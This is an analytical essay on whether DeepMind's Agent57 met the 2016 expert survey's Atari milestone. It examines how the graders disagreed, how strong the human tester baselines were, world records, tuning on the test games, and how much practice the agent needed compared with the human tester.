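# Did Agent57 beat professional game testers on all Atari games, as the 2016 AI survey asked?

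## The survey question, Agent57's result and the conflicting verdicts

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console from the late 1970s, and since the early 2010s AI researchers have used its games to test programs that learn by trial and error. In 2016 Katja Grace ran a survey asking machine learning researchers when such programs would beat professional game testers at all Atari games. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced in March 2020 that its program Agent57 had scored above the standard human reference score on every game in the usual test set of 57. People who have graded the survey since then disagree on whether this was what the question asked for. Grace thought it probably was, and a later group of survey researchers agreed with her. Two graders in 2023 marked the task as not yet done.

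### The wording

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 researchers replied in May and June 2016, about a fifth of the authors they contacted from two leading conferences. The survey included 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random.

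The full list is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The Atari entry reads: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." A second sentence gives Frostbite as an example of the harder games, which require planning toward sub-goals and had been difficult for deep Q-networks. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo piece by piece, then must get inside before freezing. The deep Q-network, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, outperformed professional game testers on 47% of games, according to a note elsewhere in the list.

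Respondents were asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that a lab with resources among the best in the field could do it in under a year if it decided to try. A successful demonstration is therefore enough to show that a task is feasible, but the task may have become feasible some time before anyone demonstrates it. The Atari entry does not define who counts as a professional game tester, which games "all Atari games" includes, or what game-specific knowledge is. The only guidance is a pair of references, one of them to the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network.

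### Learning from the screen and the score

Researchers call an Atari-playing program of this kind an agent. It starts with no instructions for the game. It receives the screen images and the score, picks a joystick move, observes what happens, and adjusts a neural network so that moves that led to points become more likely. At first it plays more or less at random, and it improves over a very large number of games. Researchers measure this practice in frames, or single screen images, rather than hours. The console shows 60 frames a second, so an hour of play is 216,000 frames.

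Hyperparameters are settings that the agent's designers choose and the agent does not learn, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. An agent that is claimed to be general should use the same hyperparameters for every game.

Researchers usually compare agents on Atari 57, a set of 57 games for the console, Frostbite among them. Each game has a human baseline, a fixed human score which for 49 of the games comes from a professional game tester. To put the games on one scale, researchers convert an agent's score into a human-normalized score:

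(agent's score − random play's score) ÷ (human baseline − random play's score)

Random play thus gets 0% and the human baseline 100%. The highest possible percentage depends on the game. In Skiing, where scores are negative because they measure time lost, random play gets −17,098.1, the human baseline is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect run gets only about 108%. In Beam Rider, DeepMind's earlier agent MuZero reached 27,469%. A few results that large can lift an agent's average far above 100% even if it fails completely at other games, so the number of games above the baseline came to matter more than the average.

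On that count, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported 57 games out of 57, compared with 51 for MuZero and 52 for R2D2, another DeepMind agent. MuZero had a higher average score but did no better than random play in Venture. The Agent57 figures are averages over six training runs, taken at the best point in training. In DeepMind's announcement of 31 March 2020, Puigdomènech and colleagues (2020) named four games on which every earlier agent of this type had consistently failed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, an agent must explore for a long time before it finds any reward, and in Solaris and Skiing it is hard to tell which earlier moves earned the reward. Frostbite, the survey's example of a hard game, was not one of the four. Agent57 beat the human baseline by only a small margin on its weakest games, with a human-normalized score of about 117% at the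 fifth percentile of games.

### The verdicts

Grace (2020) gave her opinion in *Atari early* one day after the announcement. She is the only one of the four graders who argued the case step by step, and she split it into four questions.

She first considered whether Agent57 outperformed, or could have outperformed, professional game testers. She answered yes for at least 49 games, because a professional tester had set the baseline for those, and guessed that the other games met a similar standard. She doubted that the testers were top players, because they had about two hours to practice each game and a casual online search turned up higher scores for a few of the games. Her impression was that the agent used no game-specific knowledge "under likely meanings of this somewhat ambiguous term", though she said she did not know the technical details well.

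The phrase "all Atari games" was harder for her to assess, because hundreds of games exist for the console and Agent57 played 57. She guessed that respondents had the usual test set in mind, or at most the games of the Atari 2600, and that a well-resourced lab could cover the remaining ones within a year. The unplayed games would have been a problem if the definition of "feasible" had counted only what DeepMind had already shown. She knew of no other problems with the result, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether any came up. She concluded that the task was "more likely than not" feasible.

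In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) listed the milestone as achieved, without qualification. Two of them, Zhang and Dafoe, had worked on the 2016 survey, and Dafoe by then also had an affiliation with DeepMind. Their stated reason was that Agent57 "beat the human Atari benchmark", which assumes that the human baseline and the survey's professional game testers are the same. Still, they were not lenient. They counted only two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, as achieved by January 2022, and excluded StarCraft because DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server without beating the very best.

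Zhang and colleagues had also run their own survey in late 2019, with different wording for the Atari task. They required the system to have "learned all games from scratch", meaning without human demonstrations, and asked when this would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. Agent57 fits this wording better than the original because the vague condition about knowledge has become a specific one, and the agent learned from its own play.

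The contrary verdicts came three years after the result. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), published by the research organization Rethink Priorities, counted 10 of the 32 tasks as having happened by February 2023 and marked the Atari task FALSE. The post gives no reason for this, as the justifications were left to a separate appendix. Its general rule does not explain the grade either. The author treated a task as feasible only if an AI model had already passed it in public, and admitted that this reading was probably conservative, but DeepMind had published Agent57 almost three years earlier. The objection must therefore concern the content of the task, such as the testers, the knowledge or the number of games. The post also found that AI had progressed more slowly in game playing than the experts predicted, and a TRUE for Atari would have weakened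 that finding.

Scott Alexander (2023) also marked the task as unmet without giving a reason, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. His table describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is a higher bar than the survey's "professional game testers". The survey uses "best" where that is what is meant, in the entries on Go, StarCraft and Angry Birds. But Alexander's phrase may be only shorthand, and it doesn't show that he graded by the higher bar, because his descriptions are loose in other places. For example, he describes the laundry task as folding as well as "the best humans", where the survey asked only for the level of the median clothing store employee.

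The four opinions are also not independent. Alexander commented on a draft of the Rethink Priorities post, and Grace gave feedback on the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The two-to-two split is therefore weak evidence, and neither negative verdict comes with an argument that a reader could test.

### The forecasts

The verdict matters mainly for judging the forecasters. If Agent57 counts, AI completed the task less than four years after the survey, sooner than most respondents expected. Otherwise, their forecast looks much less pessimistic.

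AI Impacts had asked the question in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and their median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their medians were 50%, 60% and 92.5%. Both groups' medians gave a 50% chance by 2026, but the first group's rose to 90% by 2031, while the second group's reached only 60% by 2036. Grace noted that just 19 and 20 people had answered the two versions, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

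Other published dates for the same 2016 answers differ because researchers combined the answers differently. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three numbers and then averaged the curves, which gave even odds after 8.8 years. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same type of two-parameter curve to each respondent's answers, but built a single curve from the median of each parameter. That curve may not resemble any respondent's, and it reaches even odds more than eight years later.

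| Survey | Method of combining the answers | Even odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Median of the raw answers | 10 years (2026) | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | Average of the individual curves | 8.8 years (early 2025) | Grace and colleagues |
| 2016 | Curve from the median parameters | Late 2033 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2019, new wording | Curve from the median parameters | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues |
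| 2022, wording of 2016 | Median answer | 2027 | Alexander |

The answer of 2027 in the last row is poor evidence that Agent57 fell short. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, more than two years after Agent57, and the median respondent still put the Atari task five years away. But the same respondents also gave 2027 for winning at poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019 and, Alexander reports, all three judges agreed that this met the survey's wording. Grace had kept such items so that the new survey would match the old one, and respondents may have assumed that any task on the list was still open. Alexander doubts that this explains everything, because they were just as wrong about five tasks that ChatGPT met three months later, for which they had predicted waits of four to ten years.

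AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 39 tasks and keeps the old definition of "feasible". Thirty-two of them also appeared in the 2022 survey, so the Atari task was evidently among them. Each task drew around 250 estimates, compared with 38 for Atari in the published table for the 2016 survey. For most of the repeated tasks, the combined forecast was earlier than in 2022.

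Whether Agent57 did what the 2016 question asked depends on how skilled the testers were, what counts as game-specific knowledge, and whether the amount of practice matters. The testers had about two hours on each game, and it is unclear how good that made them. DeepMind's researchers chose Agent57's hyperparameters after seeing results from these same games, which might count as game-specific knowledge even if nobody wrote the rules of a game into the program. The agent also practiced for billions of frames. The question sets no limit on practice, and MEME, the DeepMind agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), later reached the same baseline with 200 times less play, but it still practiced far more than the testers did.

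## How good the professional game testers were

The human baseline began with the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, in which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind compared their agent with a professional games tester. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the human score is the average over these episodes. The tester and the agent used the same emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console. The researchers turned off the sound because the agent received only the picture, and they did not let the tester save a game to retry a difficult passage.

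Two hours is enough to learn the controls and the main dangers of most Atari games, but not to master many of them. This is clearest in games against a computer opponent, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In the table of scores that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published with Agent57, the human lost by 16 points on average in Double Dunk, a basketball game in which random play loses by 19. The human also lost in Tennis and Fishing Derby, and won in Boxing by 12 points out of a possible 100. The human baseline is much stronger in other games, such as Skiing, where a perfect run takes about 33 seconds and the human needed about 43, including penalties for missed gates.

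### Baselines of uncertain origin

The 2015 paper covered 49 games. Later that year, DeepMind researchers added eight more while testing an improved deep Q-network: Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. In the Agent57 paper, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list a human score for each, but do not say who played or under what conditions. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, copied the human scores from that paper, so the later table does not provide this information either.

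Grace's guess that these eight met a similar standard matters even though it covers so few games, because they include Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, three of the four games on which every earlier agent had failed.

The other 49 baselines are also somewhat uncertain, because some of them changed after 2015. The human score in Pong rose from 9.3 in the original paper to 14.6 in Agent57's table. In Enduro, a racing game that awards a point for each car the player passes, it rose from 309.6 to 860.5. The Agent57 paper does not explain these changes. The scores for Frostbite and Private Eye are the same in both papers.

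### Thirty minutes against five

Agent57's episodes could last up to 30 minutes, compared with five for the tester's in 2015. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) explain in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. The same agent gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five, without playing any better.

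Dividing Agent57's human-normalized scores by six crudely corrects for this. It overcorrects, because many games end long before the limit. Even so, Agent57 would stay above the baseline in the 40 of 57 games where its normalized score is over 600%. Of the other 17, seven are races or contests that end by their own rules, such as Pong, Bowling and Skiing, so extra time doesn't help. The mismatch could change the result only in the remaining ten, which include Asteroids, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

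Agent57 scored 2,368 in Enduro, and a sixth of that, or five minutes' worth, is 395. That is better than the tester's 309.6 in 2015 but less than half of the 860.5 in the newer table. A human who passed 860 cars in five minutes would be more than twice as fast as Agent57, so the newer human score probably comes from longer episodes. If so, the mismatch in episode length is smaller than the 2015 rules imply, at least in this game.

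The emulator may also have given Agent57 an advantage. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that it is deterministic, so the same moves at the same moments always lead to the same result. An agent can exploit this by memorizing a successful sequence of moves, which is much harder for a person, who cannot time every move to the exact frame. The researchers' remedy is to make the emulator repeat the agent's previous move a quarter of the time. DeepMind did not do this for Agent57, and varied only the start of each episode, with a random number of idle moves. How much Agent57 gained from the determinism is unknown.

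### From Frostbite to Skiing

The size of Agent57's lead varies enormously. In Frostbite, the game that the survey question names, the normalized score is

(541,280.9 − 65.2) ÷ (4,334.7 − 65.2) ≈ 126.8, or about 12,700%.

Correcting for episode length or the tester's skill would not come close to closing a gap that large. The same calculation gives very different results for Skiing and Private Eye, a detective game in which the player searches a city for clues.

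| Game | Random play | Human baseline | Agent57 | Spread between runs | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 541,281 | 17,486 | about 12,700% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 79,716 | 29,515 | about 115% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 608 | about 101% |

In Skiing, Agent57 leads by 134 points, or about 1.3 seconds, since the score counts hundredths of a second. Each missed gate adds five seconds, so the tester would have roughly matched Agent57 by missing one fewer gate every four runs.

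Each Agent57 score is the highest value that its six-run average reached during training. An average of noisy scores moves up and down even when the agent has stopped improving, so its highest value is partly luck. The effect is negligible in Frostbite, but it could account for some or all of the lead in Skiing and Private Eye, where the lead is smaller than the spread between runs.

If the reported spread is the standard deviation across the six runs, at least one run scored below the baseline in each of Skiing and Private Eye. In Skiing, the runs beat the baseline by 134 points on average. If all six had beaten it, their standard deviation could be at most about 330, but the reported figure is 608. In Private Eye, the limit is about 24,900 and the reported figure is 29,515.

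In Private Eye, a version of R2D2 with some of Agent57's improvements scored exactly 40,700 in every run, while Never Give Up, the agent on which DeepMind built Agent57, averaged 100,000. Agent57's average of 79,716 may well combine runs that got stuck near 40,700 with runs that reached 100,000.

Still, there is good evidence that DeepMind's methods can beat the baseline in Skiing. The same version of R2D2 averaged −3,851, a normalized score of about 104%, and a variant of Agent57 that learned from shorter stretches of play averaged −4,279. These are also the best scores reached during training, but it is less likely that all three agents beat the baseline by luck. MEME later beat it too, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports only small differences between training runs in how much play MEME needed to do so.

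A milestone can be "feasible" in the survey's sense without being reliable. If the average of six runs is above the baseline, at least one run is too, and a lab could keep that one. If every training run had to succeed, the results in Skiing and Private Eye would not count.

### The world-record standard

A more common objection is that the human baseline is too low for beating it to show much. Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 of the 61 Atari games they studied on Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game scores. The median record is about 4,400% on the human-normalized scale, which means that in a typical game the record holder's lead over random play was about 44 times the tester's. The mean is about 99,300%, because a few records are vastly higher than the baseline. In their chart, they label the usual standard a "beginner" baseline, and they argue that calling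 an agent superhuman for beating it is misleading.

Fan goes further and counts an agent as superhuman only if it beats the records. The comparison below uses Fan's records and puts each score on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

| Game | Human baseline | Agent57 | World record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 0.9% | 119% | 454,830 |
| Skiing | 92% | 93% | −3,272 |
| Private Eye | 68% | 78% | 101,800 |
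| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1,219,200 |
| Video Pinball | 0.02% | 1.1% | 89,218,328 |

In Frostbite, the survey's own example of a hard game, Agent57 beat both the tester and the world record, so it meets even Fan's standard. In Skiing and Private Eye, Agent57's lead is small partly because the human baseline is unusually good. The objection is much stronger for Montezuma's Revenge, where Agent57 scored nearly twice as much as the tester but less than a hundredth of the record.

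In the median game, Agent57 got 44% of the way to the record. It reached 18 of the 57 records in Fan's table, and 15 of those were clear wins. Of the other three, Boxing was a tie at the maximum score of 100, and Toromanoff and colleagues found no registered record for Double Dunk or Tennis.

Later agents did somewhat better. GDI-H3, which Fan developed with two colleagues, matched or beat 22 records, and in 2023 LBC, a newer agent from some of the same researchers, beat 24. But an agent that beats more records is not necessarily better across the whole set. GDI-H3 fell below the ordinary human baseline in seven games, including Skiing, Private Eye and Pitfall.

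Fan states that at least 35 records remained unbroken, but that is the number left by GDI-H3 alone. The best agents for each game in the same tables had together matched or passed 27 records. The total is 28 with the correct score for MuZero in Beam Rider, because Fan's table omits a digit that appears in DeepMind's.

World records are not an entirely fair comparison either. Toromanoff and colleagues note that people set them over several hours of play, which a 30-minute limit rules out. When they removed the limit for Rainbow, a DeepMind agent from 2017, the number of records it beat rose from one to three, but its median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. The time limit therefore explains little of Rainbow's shortfall, though an agent that survives longer might gain more from removing it.

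### Testers or champions

The survey, however, asked about professional game testers, not champions. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conceded that the baseline may underestimate what humans can do, and treated it as a measure of "reasonable performance". They also acknowledged that all agents at the time were far from the best possible score in some games.

A note in the survey gives more specific support for this reply. The note, on the deep Q-network and professional game testers, gives a figure of 47%, which matches 23 of the 49 games in the 2015 paper. So "professional game testers" in the note means the tester with two hours of practice. It would be odd for the same phrase to mean a much higher standard in the Atari task, and odder still for it to mean the world record.

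The reply is weaker if someone accepts that testers are not champions but asks how well they would play after a few weeks of practice instead of two hours. In most games the extra practice would not change the result, since Agent57's median normalized score is about 1,900%. A tester who doubled the baseline's lead over random play would still lose in 50 of the 57 games.

The other seven are Skiing, Freeway, Private Eye, Pong, Surround, Bowling and Montezuma's Revenge. In some of these, more practice might not be enough to beat Agent57. It averages 20.7 out of 21 in Pong and 9.5 out of 10 in Surround, so a human would need to play almost perfectly to beat it. In Skiing, a small improvement would be enough, and a tester with more practice would probably have beaten Agent57's average. One loss is enough to change the answer, because the question is about "all Atari games".

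## Whether tuning on the test games is game-specific knowledge

The survey asked for an agent "using no game-specific knowledge", and the phrase has at least three readings. Under the narrowest, designers may not write facts about a game into the agent, such as where the keys are in Montezuma's Revenge. Under a stricter reading, they also may not choose hyperparameters separately for each game. Under the strictest, they may not choose a design based on how well it performs on the games they will later use to grade it.

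Agent57 contains no written-in facts, and its hyperparameters are the same in every game. The dispute is therefore about tuning on the test games.

### Information that DeepMind withheld

DeepMind trained a new network from scratch on each of the 57 games. It also withheld information from the agent in two smaller ways. Many Atari games ignore some of the 18 possible joystick inputs, and Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that most software libraries by default offer the agent only the useful ones, which leaves 8 in Phoenix. Agent57 had to choose among all 18 in every game. Some libraries also end the training episode whenever the player loses a life, which strongly signals that dying is bad, but Agent57 did not get this signal. In Castro's tests with a deep Q-network, both settings greatly affected scores.

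Every agent does receive some information about individual games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software through which agents play Atari games, and for each game a programmer has to write a routine that reads the score and recognizes the end of play. But this routine is part of the test rather than the agent, and the human tester could see the score too.

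### The parts of Agent57

Most of Agent57 comes from Never Give Up. To make that agent explore, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, added a bonus for novelty to the game's points. The reward at each step is

r = rₑ + β rᵢ

where rₑ is the points from the game, rᵢ is the novelty bonus and β is the exploration weight. Within an episode the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n counts the similar screens so far, so a fourth visit to the same place earns half as much as the first. A further factor, between 1 and 5, raises the bonus for screens that are also unfamiliar from earlier episodes. To judge similarity, a separate network learns to guess from two consecutive screens which move the agent made between them. Whatever the agent cannot influence doesn't help with the guess, so the network learns to ignore it.

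None of this refers to a particular game, and the bonus also worked outside Atari, in randomly generated mazes whose walls changed color at every step. But the researchers chose three of the settings, including the cap of 5, by comparing scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. They also varied the largest exploration weight and the number of policies, or ways of choosing moves, that the agent learns at once. With 32 policies and a largest weight of 0.3, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 in Pitfall and 100,000 in Private Eye, above the human baselines of about 6,500 and 69,600. With 2, 8 or 16 policies, or with a weight of 0.2 or 0.5, it scored below the baseline in both games.

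DeepMind kept 32 and 0.3 for Agent57. This is probably the best evidence that tuning on the test games mattered, but each average comes from only three runs, the Pitfall scores varied widely, and the researchers do not say that they chose these values because of these results. In five easier games the same changes made little difference, and a weight of 0.2 did slightly better than 0.3 in Gravitar, Solaris and Venture.

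Each of the 32 policies has its own exploration weight and its own discount factor γ, which makes a reward t decisions away count for γᵗ of its value. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues raised the highest discount factor from 0.997 to 0.9999. This matters a lot in Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so a run as long as the tester's 43 seconds takes about 645 decisions. At the start, the final reward counts for 14% of its value with the old maximum and 94% with the new one. The researchers call Skiing a canonical example of the difficulty of learning from distant rewards, and they might not have gone as high as 0.9999 if it had not been in the test set.

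They also write that R2D2 surpasses the human baseline in Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999. But in their appendix, its average score is −4,596, below the human score of −4,337. The claim may refer to single runs. If the reported spread of 601 is the standard deviation of the three runs, at least one scored about −4,250 or better, which is above the human baseline. In any case, R2D2 became very unstable when the researchers used this discount factor on all 57 games.

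Agent57 avoids that compromise with a bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Before each episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies. During training, it picks at random half of the time. Otherwise, it takes each policy's average score in recent episodes, adds a bonus for policies it has seldom tried, and picks the one with the highest total. In Skiing, policies with a high discount factor soon did best. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, exploratory policies did best early in training and more far-sighted ones did best later. The settings therefore differ by game, but the agent finds them by playing. The designers did tune the bandit itself. They list the values they tried, four for the number of recent episodes it considers and three for the rate of random choice, but don't say which games they used.

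Another change concerns Q, the agent's estimate of the future reward from a move. Never Give Up had one network for points and novelty together. Agent57 has one for each and adds the results:

Q = Qₑ + β Qᵢ

The older agent, Never Give Up, played little better than at random in Surround, and its failure shows why this helps. Trapping the opponent wins a point but restarts the round, so an agent rewarded for novelty gains more by continuing to explore. Badia and colleagues had already named Surround and Ice Hockey as games where exploring and scoring conflict, so DeepMind knew which test games needed the change. But the change itself is general, because splitting the estimate also solved the problem when the researchers reproduced it in a small grid world, where picking up a coin earns the only point and ends the episode.

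The clearest case of tuning is the backpropagation window, the number of consecutive decisions through which an error can be traced back to its causes. R2D2 and Never Give Up used 80 decisions, about five seconds of play. Agent57 uses 160, and its designers call the change "re-tuning".

### What happens without each part

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested these changes on ten games they call the challenging set. It consists of the four games on which every earlier agent had failed (Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing) and six others: Venture, Surround, Private Eye, Pong, Freeway and Beam Rider. In the table, a game counts as won if the agent's average is above the human baseline.

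| Agent | Games won, of 10 | Private Eye | Skiing | Solaris | Surround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | | 69,571 | −4,337 | 12,327 | 6.5 |
| R2D2 with the longer window | 6 | 21,730 | −10,784 | 52,501 | 10.0 |
| R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.9999 | 6 | 22,480 | −4,596 | 14,815 | 10.0 |
| Never Give Up with the split estimate | 8 | 63,953 | −19,818 | 44,771 | 9.8 |
| Never Give Up with the bandit | 6 | 43,823 | −4,052 | 43,964 | −7.6 |
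| Agent57 with the shorter window | 10 | 80,582 | −4,279 | 17,254 | 9.6 |
| Agent57 | 10 | 79,716 | −4,203 | 44,200 | 9.5 |

The bandit solved Skiing, where Never Give Up had scored −24,271 without it, and the split estimate solved Surround, where Never Give Up had scored −9.3. Neither change was enough alone. By the researchers' own figures, Never Give Up's score in Private Eye fell from 100,314 to 63,953 with the split, below the human baseline, although they write that the split made none of the ten games worse. The drop may be chance, because scores in that game vary so much between runs.

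The two versions of Never Give Up in the table probably had the longer window too, since their Solaris scores are close to Agent57's and far above the 17,254 that Agent57 reached with the shorter one. The researchers describe every improvement as necessary for a consistent result on these ten games, but with the shorter window Agent57's average scores still beat the human baseline on all ten, including Solaris. Agent57 therefore didn't need the longer window, the most openly tuned setting, to beat the baseline on these games. The researchers compared the two windows only on these ten, so the longer window's effect on the other 47 is unknown.

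### No games held back

A critic who accepts all of this can still object that DeepMind developed Agent57 on the same games it used to grade it. Bellemare and colleagues intended the games to be used differently. They tuned their own agents on five games, Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and then tested them on 50 others. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would run the test only once and change nothing afterwards.

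Their results show why this matters. One of their methods, DISCO, which tried to detect the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but badly on the unseen ones. It scored 755 points in Asterix, a training game, where the best method scored 987. In Zaxxon, an unseen game, it scored 70 and the best method scored 3,365.

Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, says that tuning and testing on separate games has since become less common. He warns that researchers who chase high scores risk fitting their methods to the benchmark, and he recommends tuning and evaluating on different games. In his own comparison, the ranking of two well-known agents depended heavily on which games he included.

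Agent57 is therefore not unusual in having been tuned on test games. DeepMind selected the hyperparameters of the 2015 deep Q-network, the agent that the survey cited, on five games that were also part of its test, including Pong and Breakout. If such tuning were game-specific knowledge, the deep Q-network would have had some too. Respondents who knew the paper had little reason to think that the condition ruled it out.

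The better defense of Agent57 is that a general method is one that adapts to each game. A person who switches from Pong to Pitfall also explores more and plans further ahead, and few people would call that prior knowledge of Pitfall. The designers' choices carry very little information about the games, since choosing 160 steps over 80 doesn't reveal where the treasure is.

This answers the objection about built-in knowledge, but not the worry about DISCO. A few choices can contain almost no information about a game and still determine whether the agent beats the baseline in it, as the number of policies seems to have done in Pitfall and Private Eye. Tuning makes it uncertain whether the same settings would work in games that DeepMind never tried, which the survey includes by asking about "all Atari games".

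More recent criticism of Atari agents is mostly about how they handle changes to a game, rather than tuning. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster and more easily modified version of the Atari test software, cites analyses in which agents relied on very specific visual cues and often failed completely after researchers simplified a game or altered its appearance. A human tester would hardly notice some of these changes. But the agents learned the cues through practice, which the survey question allows on each game before the test, so nobody built this knowledge in. An agent that fails on a recolored Pong may still be able to learn that version from scratch.

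### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, a rival agent, shows what built-in knowledge looks like. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one by restoring a saved emulator state, and explores from there with random moves. A network then learns to play from the best sequences of moves. To decide whether two situations are the same, the basic version shrinks each screen to a small, coarse gray image and compares the results. It sets the image size and the number of gray shades automatically during play.

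Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) state in *First return, then explore* that this shrinking needs no game-specific knowledge. In a separate version for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, they supplied the player's room and position, and for Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys. The average score rose from 43,791 to 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 6,954 to 102,571 in Pitfall. Agent57, which had no such help, scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 in Pitfall.

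The team used the phrase in this narrow sense from the start. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the agent, distinguishes a version that "does not harness game-specific domain knowledge" from one that does.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, judges even the basic version more severely, calling its shrinking function "highly specific to Atari". Both descriptions can be correct. The function contains no facts about any one game, but it works because a tiny gray image often shows where the player is on an Atari screen, which would not be true of a photograph of a street. But knowledge that applies to Atari games in general is not game-specific, and the survey asked only about Atari. Agent57 needs the same allowance, since it also receives gray images and repeats each move for four frames, as is standard for Atari agents.

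### From 57 games to all of them

Companies released more than 500 original games for the Atari 2600, so Agent57 played roughly a tenth of them. Grace argued that Agent57's success should carry over to the rest because of how researchers had picked the games. Bellemare and colleagues started from the 381 titles that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in their software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 of these at random for their test set. Grace saw no reason why the selection criteria should favor easy games.

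She also wrote that 55 of the 57 games came from that paper, which is not quite right. Journey Escape was in the randomly drawn 2012 test set but is not in Atari 57, so at most 49 of the 57 games can come from that draw. The difference is too small to undermine her argument.

If six of the 123 eligible games were too hard for Agent57, a random draw of 50 would miss all six only about 4% of the time. With just two such games, it would miss both about 35% of the time. Winning every game in the sample is thus good evidence that Agent57 could win nearly all of the eligible games, but weaker evidence that it could win all of them. It provides no direct evidence about the games that were not eligible.

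The calculation also assumes that the designers fixed the method before they saw the sample, which they did not. Grace recognized that researchers had spent about eight years developing methods on these games, and that a different draw might have led them to different methods. She still thought a year would probably be enough to close any gap, which is a reasonable guess, given that the fixes for Surround and Skiing were general. A direct test would be to train Agent57 with unchanged settings on eligible games outside the 57 and have a professional tester play them too, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report Atari scores only for the 57.

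## Billions of frames against two hours of practice

At 60 frames a second, the tester's two hours on a game come to 432,000 frames. Agent57 needed far more. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that it passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took much longer on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. It passed the baseline on Skiing last, after 78 billion frames. These figures are per game, so the agent played the equivalent of 41 years of Skiing.

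| Player | Frames per game | Continuous play | Multiple of the tester's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 432,000 | 2 hours | 1 |
| Deep Q-network (2015) | 200 million | 39 days | 460 |
| MEME, all 57 games | 390 million | 75 days | 900 |
| Agent57, first 51 games | 5 billion | 2.6 years | 11,600 |
| Agent57, all 57 games | 78 billion | 41 years | 180,000 |

The researchers blame the high discount factor for the delay in Skiing. An agent that gives distant rewards nearly full weight has to predict a total that varies widely between episodes, which takes more data.

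The real time was much shorter, because 256 copies of the agent played at once and sent their experience to a single learner. Each copy performed about 260 steps a second. At that rate, 78 billion frames took about 3.4 days if a step means one decision, which lasts four frames, or 13.6 days if it means one frame. Even at the slower speed, a lab with one such setup could train the 51 quicker games one after another in about 44 days and the other six in at most 81. Together, that is well under the year that the survey's definition of "feasible" allows, and a large lab would train many games at the same time.

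### Limits on practice elsewhere in the survey

The Atari task sets no limit on practice, but three other tasks in the list published by Grace and colleagues do. One is to beat human novices on half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Another is to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after playing it for less than ten minutes, although the program may train on other games first. The third is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. A note on the Go task gives estimates of 50,000 games played by the champion Lee Sedol and a hundred million by DeepMind's AlphaGo.

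AlphaGo had beaten Lee two months before the survey, so the Go task was a new challenge only because it limited practice. Respondents treated that limit as a large extra demand and gave the task even odds only after 17.6 years. A note on the 20-minute Atari task mentions that the deep Q-network had used hundreds of hours of play. The survey's designers therefore knew how slowly these agents learned, and they limited practice in one Atari task but not the other. This is good evidence that they did not intend a limit in the task that Agent57 attempted.

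It is weaker evidence of how respondents understood the question. Each saw four of the 32 tasks, so only about 27% of those who answered the all-Atari task would also have seen at least one of the three tasks with a limit. The others had no such task to compare it with.

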